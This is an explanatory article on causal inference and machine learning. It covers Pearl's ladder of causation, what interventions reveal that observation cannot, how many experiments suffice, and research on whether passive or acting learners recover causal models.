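# Can AI systems that act learn causes that passive predictors cannot?

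## What is the causal critique, and why might acting answer it?

The causal critique of machine learning is the argument that a system which only learns to predict recorded data can learn which things occur together, but not which things cause which. Its best-known advocate is Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The critique applies widely, since language models and image classifiers both learn largely from data that somebody else collected. A common reply is that many AI systems now play games, run code, query software tools and carry out experiments, so they can observe the results of their own actions. The strength of this reply depends on what actions can reveal that recorded data cannot, and on what a learning system learns from that extra information.

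### Two coins

Suppose a researcher has a long record of two quantities, X and Y, each of which is either 0 or 1. They always agree, and each is 1 about half the time. At least two models could produce this record. In model 1, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model 2, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and neither affects the other. Both models produce the same records with the same probabilities, so the researcher can't tell from the record alone which one produced it.

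Now suppose someone sets X to 1, regardless of the coin. In model 1, Y becomes 1 with probability 1. In model 2, Y still follows the hidden coin, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. Setting a variable from outside the system is called an *intervention*, written do(X=1). The "do" distinguishes P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the chance that Y is 1 when someone makes X equal 1, from P(Y=1 | X=1), the chance that Y is 1 in cases where X happened to be 1. Ordinary probability notation does not express this difference. Records of a system that the learner did not disturb are *observational data*, and records of what happened after someone set a variable from outside are *interventional data*.

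Each of the two models is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable comes about. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by its unobserved background variables, its observed variables, a function that computes each observed variable from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. If U is an unobserved fair coin flip, model 1 is X ← U, Y ← X, and model 2 is X ← U, Y ← U. The do-operator changes these equations. For example, do(X=1) replaces the equation for X with X ← 1 and leaves the others as they were. Recomputing then sets Y to 1 in model 1 but doesn't affect Y in model 2, where the equation for Y doesn't include X.

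A *causal graph* omits the details of the equations and shows only an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no cycles. Model 1 has an arrow from X to Y. Model 2 has arrows from the hidden coin to both X and Y. The hidden coin is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels, which he calls the *ladder of causation*. The first is association (seeing), which covers what observing X reveals about Y. The second is intervention (doing), which covers what happens to Y if I set X. The third is the *counterfactual* (imagining), which covers what would have happened in a particular past case had X been different. For example, if X and Y were both 1, what would Y have been had X been 0? The two coin models give the same answers at the first level but different answers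 above it.

| Question | Model 1: Y copies X | Model 2: a hidden coin sets both |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: how often is Y=1 in the cases where X=1? | always | always |
| Doing: how often is Y=1 after do(X=1)? | always | half the time |
| Imagining: X and Y were both 1. What would Y have been had X been 0? | 0 | 1 |

Confounding can make a harmful treatment look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95 percent of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of the patients with hypertension and to 10 percent of the rest. Resistant patients who take the drug all survive, and the others who take it all die. In the records, 74 percent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. But if doctors gave it to everyone,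 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to no one. The drug went mostly to resistant patients, most of whom would have survived without it, so even a system that had learned to predict survival perfectly from these records would recommend the wrong policy.

### What the records leave open

A quantity is *identifiable* when the given kind of data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. In the coin example, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable from observational data alone, however large the sample.

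The coin example is typical, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved with their causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any structural causal model, the levels of the ladder stay distinct. Complete knowledge at one level leaves some question at the next level unanswered, because another model matches the first up to that level but differs above it. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one where two levels collapse into each other.

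Observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. The proof reproduces any dependence among the observed variables with a single hidden variable that drives them all, which is model 2 on a larger scale. If the variables show no dependence, the proof does the reverse, using a real effect that produces no correlation. For example, a patient's treatment and recovery might depend on two hidden fair coins. Patients are treated when the coins match, and recover when the first coin is heads. Treatment would also cure patients with tails first and heads second, but they never receive it because their coins don't match. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent, since half of patients recover whether or not they are treated. If everybody were treated, three quarters would recover.

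The exceptions that "almost" allows for lie higher up, between intervention and counterfactuals, and model 1 is one of them. In that model Y copies X without any noise, so someone who knew the result of every possible experiment on the two variables could also answer every counterfactual question about them. Such exceptions have probability zero under a smooth distribution, but they can still occur. For example, a light switch and its lamp are much more like model 1 than like a model drawn at random.

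The theorem also has a premise that is easy to lose in the retelling: it concerns a learner with data from the lower level and nothing else. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that it is no general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding assumptions that bridge the levels. The drug example shows how. Suppose an analyst knows the causal graph, and so knows that doctors choose the treatment by looking at hypertension and at nothing else that matters for survival. Then a standard formula applies, in which Z is the variable the doctors looked at:

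P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

This means comparing treated and untreated patients separately among those with hypertension and those without, then averaging the two comparisons, weighting each by its group's share of the whole population. For the invented population, this gives the correct survival rates without a trial, 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it. But the method depends on knowing the graph, and that knowledge did not come from the records.

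### Pearl's case against machine learning

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, applied the ladder to the machine learning of the time. He argued that learning systems improve by tuning parameters over a stream of inputs, and that what they learn this way is almost entirely statistical. They can learn what a symptom indicates about a disease, but they can't work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Sales records also can't show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because past price rises took place under particular market conditions.

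He expected the objection that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because its practitioners try to avoid overfitting. He answered that the goal of the optimisation makes no difference. A system stays on the bottom level as long as it "optimizes some property of the observed data" without reference to the world outside the data. The coin example supports him. A network that predicts Y from X makes no errors under either model, and changing its size, its training objective or the number of records could not help it distinguish between the two.

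That argument is sound for learners that only observe, but Pearl named two kinds of learner that also act. A child learns the effects of interventions through "playful manipulation of the environment", and AI planners gain the same kind of knowledge by carrying out the actions available to them. Pearl's own premises therefore suggest the reply that AI systems now act.

He also concluded more broadly that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", meaning machines without a representation of how the world produces the data. The hierarchy theorem lends this little support because it limits only what a given kind of data can determine. It doesn't establish which machines could build a causal model for themselves if given richer data.

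### What acting adds

If a learner sets X to 1 ten times, Y will be 1 every time under model 1, but under model 2 the chance of ten ones is only 1 in 1,024. Ten trials can therefore distinguish two models that no amount of passive data could. This works because the learner has cut the link between X and whatever normally determines it, which is also why medical trials assign treatments at random. Acting helps only if it cuts that link. An agent that could see the hidden coin and always set X to match it would produce the same record as before, which fits both models equally well.

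The main method for training systems that act is *reinforcement learning*. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward. To collect more reward, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. A *passive learner* learns from data whose collection it did not influence. A language model is a passive learner during its first and longest phase of training, when it learns to predict text from the web.

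The same language model can still experiment later. It can propose a test, read the result and use it in the next step, while its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same. Using information from the current input or interaction in this way is called *in-context learning*. Language models relied on it in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026), which had them test objects to discover a hidden causal rule.

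Pearl has since moved some way towards this reply. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still on the bottom level, as they had written in *The Book of Why* five years earlier. Pearl said that this had changed, and that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain information from the upper levels. For example, a sentence reporting that a drug trial failed conveys interventional knowledge, even to a system that took no part in the trial. This concession is about language models and does not change the mathematics.

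Mackenzie then raised reinforcement learning, which trains machines on interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues list it at the level of intervention in their table of the ladder, without further comment. Pearl placed it lower, at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has not tried. Nor can it combine what it knows about doing A and doing B to predict the effect of doing both. For that it would need a causal model. Taken literally, this is too strong, since chess networks score moves they have never tried, on the assumption that similar positions have similar values. But the trials alone do not determine what an untried move or combination would do. Predicting that also requires some assumption about how the moves work.

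Pearl's later remarks keep to roughly this position. In *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an undated interview published by causaLens, a company that promotes causal AI, he allowed that a system might in principle manage with a list of every causal question and its answer. He described a causal model as a compact alternative that generates the answers on demand. In a January podcast conversation, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), he said that language models summarise world models that people wrote down, and do not discover such models from data. They receive hospital records, for example, through doctors' interpretations. He also repeated that scaling up will not overcome certain mathematical limits. Yet he thought that any intelligent system must explore its surroundings, "like a baby in a crib" finding out why one toy makes a noise and another does not. In November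 2026, *QOTD* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quoted his older, blunter line that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence".

### Data, training and use

People who argue about whether acting answers the critique often have different questions in mind. One may be asking whether the data suffice to determine what causes what, another whether training extracts a causal model from those data, and a third whether the finished system uses that model when it matters. A system can meet either of the first two conditions and still fail the next.

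Whether the data are enough to identify causes is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on how clever the learner is. The hierarchy theorem and most of what Pearl wrote in 2018 address this question. In the coin example, the learner can't identify the cause from observational data but can do so with a handful of interventions.

Training can fail to produce a causal model even when the data are sufficient to recover one. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent in the world of model 1 is rewarded whenever Y is 1. It tries both settings of X, finds that X=1 brings the reward, and settles on that. Its experience contained everything needed to recover the equation Y ← X, but the policy it learned may only be "choose X=1". If the reward were then given for Y=0 instead, an agent that had learned the equation would switch to X=0 at once, while one that had learned only to choose X=1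 would have to start again.

A system may also have causal knowledge without using it. Pearl told Mackenzie that he had given ChatGPT a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held fire. ChatGPT first replied that shooting people is dangerous. After several more prompts, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+: the prisoner would still be dead, because the second rifleman would have fired on the same signal. ChatGPT may have had the relevant knowledge all along and failed to apply it until prompted further. Pearl thought instead that it had no causal model, and that it would need prompting from scratch for a puzzle about inoculations with the same structure. We can't tell from the exchange which explanation is right, particularly because the prompts had supplied some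 of the premises. A fairer test would use a different story with the same structure and give no hints.

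## What do experiments reveal that observation cannot?

Observation cannot determine any of the causal structure when there are just two correlated variables, as in the coin example, but it can determine part of the causal graph when there are three or more. How much an experiment adds depends on what observation leaves undetermined.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables, A, B and C, can each be 0 or 1. In the chain A→B→C, A is a fair coin, B matches A 90 percent of the time, and C matches B 90 percent of the time. In the fork A←B→C, B is the fair coin, and A and C each match it 90 percent of the time. In both models, all three variables are correlated, but A gives no further information about C once B is known. Every combination of values has the same probability under both models, so no record of observations can favour one over the other. Causal graphs that imply the same conditional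 independences are *Markov equivalent*, and testing independences in observational data can't tell them apart. The reversed chain A←B←C is also equivalent to these two.

In the collider A→B←C, A and C are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same B. For example, if a lamp lights when either of two switches is on, someone who sees the lamp lit and one switch off can infer that the other is on. Observation can therefore recognise a collider. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 possible graphs on three variables into 11 classes, where observation cannot distinguish graphs in the same class. Only four graphs have a class to themselves: the three colliders and the graph with no arrows. The six graphs that link every pair directly all share one class, so observation cannot determine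 the direction of any of their arrows.

A single intervention distinguishes the chain from the fork. The table gives the chance that each of the other variables is 1 after someone sets one variable to 1.

| Intervention | Chain A→B→C | Fork A←B→C | Reversed chain A←B←C |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=1) | B 90%, C 82% | B 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| do(B=1) | A 50%, C 90% | A 90%, C 90% | A 90%, C 50% |
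| do(C=1) | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% | A 82%, B 90% |

Setting B distinguishes all three graphs. Setting A distinguishes the chain from the fork, but not the fork from the reversed chain. Setting C does not distinguish the chain from the fork, because C is an effect in both.

Randomising B works the same way. A coin toss replaces B's equation, which removes every arrow into B, so whatever still correlates with B must be one of its effects. But the experiment also hides B's causes. If A and B stop correlating when someone randomises B, either A causes B or the two have no direct link, and this experiment can't show which.

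### How many experiments are enough?

One traditional method tests each pair of variables by varying one while holding every variable outside the pair constant, and repeats this for every setting of those held constant. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculated that this could take 295,245 experiments. They proved that N−1 experiments are enough for N variables (when N is more than 2) if each experiment randomises at most one variable, so ten genes need at most nine.

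Fewer experiments are needed because correlations among the variables that the experimenter leaves alone still show which pairs have a direct link. Randomising a variable then settles the direction of every link that touches it. For N variables, N−1 experiments are enough, because each of the last variable's links connects it to a variable that has already been randomised. In the worst case, no strategy can use fewer, even one that chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

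Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2005) showed that about log2(N)+1 experiments are then enough for N variables, and in the worst case necessary. For eight variables, this means four experiments instead of seven. If the eight variables are labelled 000 to 111 in binary, the first experiment randomises the four whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. If the two correlate whatever else the analyst holds fixed, the arrow runs from the randomised one to the other. If they don't, there may be a reverse arrow or none. A fourth round of pure observation decides between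 these by showing which pairs have a direct link. This round is necessary because all three experiments randomise variable 111. Without that variable, three experiments are enough for the other seven.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions:

- There are no hidden confounders: the data include every common cause of the variables.
- There are no feedback loops, and the way cases enter the data doesn't create correlations of its own.
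- Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, so two effects never cancel out exactly. This assumption is called *faithfulness*.
- The learner knows all the independences perfectly, as if from unlimited data.
- The experimenter can randomise every variable and, for the smaller number, many of them independently at once.

Hidden common causes matter most here. Randomising a variable protects conclusions about that variable's effects, but getting by with so few experiments also means relying on correlations between variables that nobody randomised, and a hidden common cause can make two of those look directly linked. In 2004, Eberhardt and colleagues called hidden common causes "the typical scientific situation" and said that N variables then generally require more than N−1 experiments, but they gave no bound on how many. A year later, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured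 that N experiments would always suffice if each randomised a single variable, or 2·log2(N) if each could randomise several at once. For eight variables, that would be eight experiments or six.

### Two switches

Finding every arrow in a causal diagram is not enough to predict what a combination of actions will do. We can test Pearl's remark to Mackenzie about doing both A and B with two switches. Suppose switches A and B stay off unless someone presses them, and a lamp Y follows one of two rules.

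| Switches pressed | Y = A or B | Y = exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | off | off |
| A only | on | on |
| B only | on | on |
| both | on | off |

The two rules have the same causal graph, A→Y←B, and give different results only when someone presses both switches. So Pearl is right that testing one switch at a time doesn't determine the joint effect, even when the whole graph is known and there is no confounding.

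With two switches, an agent can press both to see what happens, which takes one extra trial. But 20 switches have 1,048,576 combinations, too many for an agent to try them all. In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) warned about data of this kind, in which no two switches were ever on together. A flexible model trained on such data will still predict something for the pair, but they saw no reason to expect its built-in biases to supply the missing information.

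Saengkyongam and Silva (2020) showed in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* that confounding can keep the natural record from helping even if the switches were sometimes on together. In their example, a hidden coin affects both switches and the outcome. Two models agree on the natural record and on every single-switch experiment, and differ only when someone holds the first switch off and the second on. If the experimenter forces the second switch on and leaves the first alone, the first is off only when the coin has come up tails, and then the outcome is 0 in both models.

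### Assumptions that make combinations predictable

Saengkyongam and Silva also found conditions under which single interventions do determine joint ones. The outcome can be any function f of the actions, however much they interact, but the noise must be Gaussian (bell-shaped) and add on to f. The noise in the actions and the noise in the outcome may correlate, and this is how confounding enters. With two actions,

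E[Y | X₁=x₁, X₂=x₂] = f(x₁, x₂) + E[U | X₁=x₁, X₂=x₂]

where U is the noise in the outcome. The left side is the average outcome in the natural record, f is the joint effect, and the last term is the bias from confounding. With Gaussian noise, this bias is a weighted sum of the noise in the two actions, and the single-variable experiments reveal the weights. Subtracting the bias leaves f. The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph. And since Gaussian noise can take any value, the natural record contains every combination of actions sooner or later, which the record of the two switches never does.

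In *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) allowed discrete variables and any kind of noise, but required the outcome to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each action together with its own confounder. The data must also cover the same range of action settings with and without interventions. On synthetic data, their method did about as well as models trained directly on joint experiments. They argue that additivity is often reasonable in pharmacology, where many drugs have roughly additive effects unless a specific mechanism makes them interact. Additivity fails for both lamps, because adding the effects of the two switches would give Y = 2, which neither rule produces.

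Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues assume less about how effects combine and more about which actions interact. Suppose there are three switches, the first two act on one part of a system, and the last two act on another. The distribution of the outcomes x is then proportional to a product of two factors, one for each part. Writing 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off,

p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 1,1,0) · p(x; 0,1,1) / p(x; 0,1,0)

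All three distributions on the right come from experiments already done, so the learner can predict what happens with all the switches on without trying that combination. Six of the eight combinations determine the other two in this way. The method allows for hidden variables and feedback, but someone has to know or find out which switches share a part.

A learner whose model is made of reusable parts can predict the effect of an action that nobody has tried, provided it has seen how each part responds to the relevant inputs. Suppose pumps A and B each add six litres to a tank that overflows above ten. An agent has run each pump alone and seen no overflow. It has also watched rain fill the tank, so it knows about the ten-litre limit. If it models the water level, it can predict that running both pumps will cause a flood. An agent that recorded only that neither pump caused a flood alone couldn't.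 Pearl would call a model of the water level causal, and none of these results rules out an agent learning one. But the agent must also assume that the parts work the same way in new combinations, which the single-pump trials didn't show.

### When the learner sees only pixels

So far we have assumed that the learner starts with a list of variables. A robot with a camera receives pixels instead, and no single pixel causes much. Scientists have a similar problem. *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* gives the example of brain scans, in which researchers group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and then look for causal links between the groups. The usual algorithms don't check whether the grouping was right.

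*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the variables as well as the causal arrows between them. Suppose hidden variables Z, such as the heights of two balls, produce an image X = g(Z) through an unknown function g. The learner looks for an encoder that turns the image back into Z. Reconstructing every image perfectly doesn't guarantee that it has found one, because an encoder could output the sum and difference of the heights and a suitable decoder would still reproduce every image. The learner also can't recover the original names and units, so success means that each learned coordinate matches one true variable, up to relabelling and a reversible change of scale, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) contains a proof that interventional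 data alone can't remove these ambiguities of label and scale.

Interventions can rule out the sum and the difference of the two balls' heights as coordinates of the encoder. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) considers a batch of images in which someone has fixed one hidden variable, such as the height of ball 2, while everything else varies. The encoder must keep one coordinate constant across the batch. The sum and the difference both change whenever ball 1 moves, so neither can be that coordinate.

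The proof covers the case where g is a polynomial. Reconstruction alone then limits the encoder to weighted sums of the true variables, plus a constant. If such a sum stays constant when the height of ball 2 is fixed and the other variables move freely, their weights must be zero, so the sum depends only on that height. The images must be grouped by intervention, but they don't need labels for which variable was fixed or at what value. Weaker interventions, which leave some influence from the variable's usual causes, may only separate the variables into groups.

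With polynomial data and causally linked hidden variables, Ahuja and colleagues' method scored at least 95 out of 100 on a measure of how well the learned coordinates match the true ones, using one intervention per variable. It did worse on rendered images of two balls, even though each image had only four hidden coordinates. When interventions fixed each coordinate at one value, scores were between 33 and 43, and with five values they were between 77 and 88. Going from five to nine changed little, and the method still didn't recover the coordinates perfectly.

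*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where hidden variables affect one another linearly and the observed data are a linear mixture of them. To identify the causal model, one intervention per hidden variable, plus data from the undisturbed system, is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The method compares the correlations in the data before and after each intervention. The change is simpler when the target has no causes of its own, so the learner can find those variables first and then work down the graph from causes to effects.

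Later results weaken the requirement that each intervention act cleanly on a single variable. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner can recover the full hidden graph from changes that affect several unknown variables at once and alter the influence of their causes without cutting it. The mixing can be almost any smooth reversible function, but the hidden variables must follow a restricted noise model and the environments must differ in enough ways. A chain of three hidden variables requires at least thirteen environments. Even then, a recovered variable can remain mixed with some of its direct causes.

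*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of interventions needed by having each one fix several variables. In a linear system with d hidden variables, a number of interventions proportional to log(d) is then enough, and the learner doesn't have to know which variables each one fixes. For every pair of variables, each must be fixed in some experiment that leaves the other free. Five experiments can meet this condition for eight variables if each variable is fixed in a different pair of experiments. The learner also needs recordings of the undisturbed system at two noise levels.

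These theorems show that acting can reveal the variables themselves, which goes beyond what Pearl's critique required, but they are far from describing an ordinary robot. *ROPES* (2025), one of the closer attempts, treats images recorded under different motor settings as interventions and tries to recover the angles of a robot's joints. The robot controls these angles directly, which makes them a natural place to start. Testing is also difficult because real scenes don't come with a list of their true causal variables, so *CausalVerse* (2025) uses realistic simulations in which the programmers know those variables. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) includes simulations of robots touching objects, but cautions that they don't establish a general guarantee of recovering the causal graph.

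### Limits for every learner

An agent can't set some variables, such as the weather, a person's age or the mass of the Moon. Eberhardt and colleagues' proof that N−1 experiments can be necessary shows what may then remain unknown. Suppose two linked variables both cause all the others, and the experimenter can randomise everything except those two. Every experiment will confirm that the two are linked, but none will show which causes which. When variables are hidden, even whether they are linked can remain unknown. Squires and colleagues give two models that produce the same data when someone disturbs only one of two hidden variables, although the variables are causally linked in one model and independent in the other. Variables that nobody can set sometimes change naturally, and Ng and colleagues' theorem applies to those changes too, if they behave like interventions and there are enough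 of them.

Real interventions are also imprecise. A robot that pushes a cup may shake the table, so if a spoon falls, either the push or the shaking could be the cause. Ng and colleagues point out that techniques for altering gene activity often leave some of the normal influences on the gene in place. In Squires and colleagues' linear setting, interventions of this kind reveal which variables lie upstream of which, but not which links are direct. Even when the data and assumptions determine a unique hidden model, up to order and scale, that model may misdescribe what the available actions do, as *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows with a constructed example.

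Finally, every experimenter has a limited number of trials. Ten were plenty for the coins because the effect was total. If an action raises the chance of an outcome from 50 to 60 percent, an experiment needs nearly 400 trials with the action and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the action raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent, the experiment needs about 39,000 of each. Eberhardt and colleagues stressed that their counts of experiments leave this out, because they treat each choice of what to randomise as one experiment, however many trials it takes. For hidden variables in a linear system, Lee and colleagues calculated how strong a causal link must be for their method to be sure to find it. The method needs roughly four times as much data to find links half as strong, or to handle twice as many hidden variables.

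## Can a passive learner gain causal knowledge from records of experiments?

A passive learner can still receive interventional data, such as the report on a failed drug trial described earlier. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what observational data can determine, but the results of an experiment are interventional even if the learner had no part in it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the training text of language models includes scientific articles and descriptions of people debugging programs. Fiction also contains interventions, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of Alice in Wonderland eating a cake to find out whether it will make her larger or smaller.

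The record must show which values somebody set. Suppose a hidden coin sets both X and Y, as in model 2. Half the rows in a log come from trials in which an experimenter instead set X by tossing a separate coin. X and Y agree in all the natural rows and in half of the trial rows, so they agree 75 percent of the time overall. If the log doesn't mark the trials, it looks the same as one from a world where Y copies X with a 25 percent error rate. If the trials are marked, their rows show that X has no effect on Y. Text usually marks interventions, with phrases like "we gave the patients" or "I restarted the server". A marked record can still mislead if the person chose X using information that the record omits.

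### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to do new experiments successfully by reading a textbook of past ones. They argued that this is possible in principle if the expert in the textbook works in two stages, first setting each variable in turn and watching the others, then using the results to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it on a system it has never seen. It then has all the information it needs, so in principle it can choose as well as the expert would.

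The test used systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in each episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, setting one variable to 4 or −4 each time, and then had to make a named variable as large as possible. It was trained only to predict an expert program's next action, and took no actions of its own during training. The training data covered 1,277 graph structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the hardest tests, setting D was the best way to increase E. The agent had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could affect E just because other variables affected one another.

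The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler rules can also earn some reward, so the researchers compared its choices with four of them. One repeated the experiment that had given the target its highest value, another chose the variable that had changed the target most, and two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's more often than any of these rules did.

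The agent needed to experiment during the test. When the researchers only let it watch the system, in both training and testing, it did much worse, even on graphs of the kind it had trained on. So the agent had passively learned a method for finding causes, but it discovered that D affects E by doing its own experiment. Learning the method also required varied examples. With 428 graph structures in the training data instead of 1,277, the agent did less well on new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly.

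### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated room, where they saw objects as pixels. An object earned a reward if it was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, but the agent wasn't told which feature counted in that episode. It could, for example, use a magic wand to change an object's colour, then pick up the odd one out to see whether colour counted. The agents learned this task much better from an expert's actions if they also had to predict sentences explaining the experiments' results.

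In a further test, the training data were completely confounded. The rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents that learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations of another feature chose by that feature instead. The researchers suggest that language could therefore be the reference to "the world outside the data" that Pearl had demanded. But an agent that learns this way depends on whoever wrote the explanations to name the right feature, because the rest of the data could not correct a mistake.

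The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the player tried changing colour, shape and texture in turn and then used the results. Only two of these features were ever the right one in the examples. The model then played a game in which the third was right. It could do this if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably with both, but failed with neither. It did far worse when the example player stopped experimenting after finding the right feature. Texture was tested last, so if it was never the right feature in the examples, the model never saw the player test it.

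The researchers also chose each prompt from ten candidates, using the model's scores on the two familiar features, so the result is evidence of what Chinchilla could do with good examples but doesn't show that it would experiment on its own. Lampinen and colleagues wrote that active learning can be much more effective, and that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. They expected systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had few experiments to choose from.

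### A transformer that learned causal models from text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested a passive learner that could not experiment even after training. They invented a simple language for describing structural causal models with four variables, V1 to V4, of the form

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij · V_i

where U_j is Gaussian noise, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the strength of the arrow from V_i to V_j. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 59,049 possible models. They trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in two kinds of text:

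- Data strings gave a four-letter code for one of the models, up to two interventions, and a noisy sample of the values that resulted.
- Inference strings gave the code, one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct answer to the resulting counterfactual question, as a mean and a standard deviation for each variable.

For a random 1,000 of the models, the network saw only data strings. It therefore had no examples of counterfactual answers about them.

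Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: work out the noise in the observed case, change the variable, and recompute with the same noise. Suppose V2 = V1 + U2, and in some case V1 was 1.0 and V2 was 1.2. Then U2 must have been 0.2, so if V1 had been −2.0, V2 would have been −1.8. This works because the equations are linear and the noise is additive. In general, interventional data don't determine counterfactuals without assumptions of this kind.

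On the 1,000 models, the network's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.017 on the models for which it had seen both kinds of text. Always guessing the overall average would have given errors of 2.237 and 2.340. The language rounds numbers to one decimal place, so the network was nearly always right. It can't have memorised these answers, so it must have worked out something equivalent to each model's weights from the data strings, then applied a procedure it had learned from the other models.

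To look for the weights inside the network, the researchers trained linear decoders, which are simple classifiers, to predict each weight from the network's internal activity just after it had processed the model's code. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The decoders reached 100 percent accuracy by layer 6 for the constant in V1's equation, but only 65 to 77 percent at the best layer for the six arrows. Since the network's answers were almost perfect, it must have held much of the information in a form, or at a place in the text, that these decoders could not read.

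The researchers also altered the network's internal activity. In one example, the arrow from V1 to V2 had weight 0, and they adjusted the activity in layer 3 until the decoder read the weight as 1. The network's answers then changed to those that would be correct if the arrow existed. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the network used the information the decoder read. But the decoders were right about this arrow only 40 percent of the time at layer 3, so we can't tell much from one successful edit about how reliably such edits work.

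Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction may be enough for causal models to emerge inside a neural network. This counts against Pearl's view that a system which only optimises a fit to its data must stay on the bottom level, at least when the data describe interventions. However, their experiment doesn't test whether a network can use records of interventions to decide which way an arrow points, which is one of the hardest parts of finding causes. In all 59,049 models, a variable can affect only variables with higher numbers, and there are no hidden confounders. A learner that had picked up these two facts could find every weight from observational data by regressing each variable on the ones before it.

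### Reading causes from a forecasting model

If prediction leads networks to learn causal structure, it might be possible to extract a causal graph from any good forecasting model. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) report that a result of theirs that seemed to support this failed their own checks. They had trained a type of network called Mamba to predict the next step of several time series, then multiplied its output weights by its input weights. A large entry in the product had seemed to show that one series caused another.

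Each method's score is how often it ranked a true causal link above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A plain linear model matched or beat the Mamba network on all six simulated datasets. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulated system whose true links are known, the Mamba network scored 0.72. PCMCI, an established causal discovery method, scored 0.99, and Granger causality, a simple test of whether one series helps predict another, scored 0.98.

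Interventional data also seemed to help their method more than it helped Lasso, a standard form of regression, with p-values below 0.00001 in all 12 settings. But adding it also made the dataset bigger, and about 60 percent of the advantage disappeared when they compared the interventional dataset with an equally large observational one. Their interventions also gave the chosen variable a new random value at every step. When they held it constant instead, the advantage averaged 0.002 and was significant in only 3 of the 12 settings. A small benefit remained under random values, but the Granger test gained as much or more from the same data when there were 20 or 30 variables.

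Records of interventions may still be useful. Giving a variable random values is also an intervention, and a variable held constant gives a forecasting method little variation to learn from. The checks rule out only that this network had a special ability to extract causes. They also concern only one way of reading a network. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their decoders on thousands of models with known weights, and nobody has those weights for real data.

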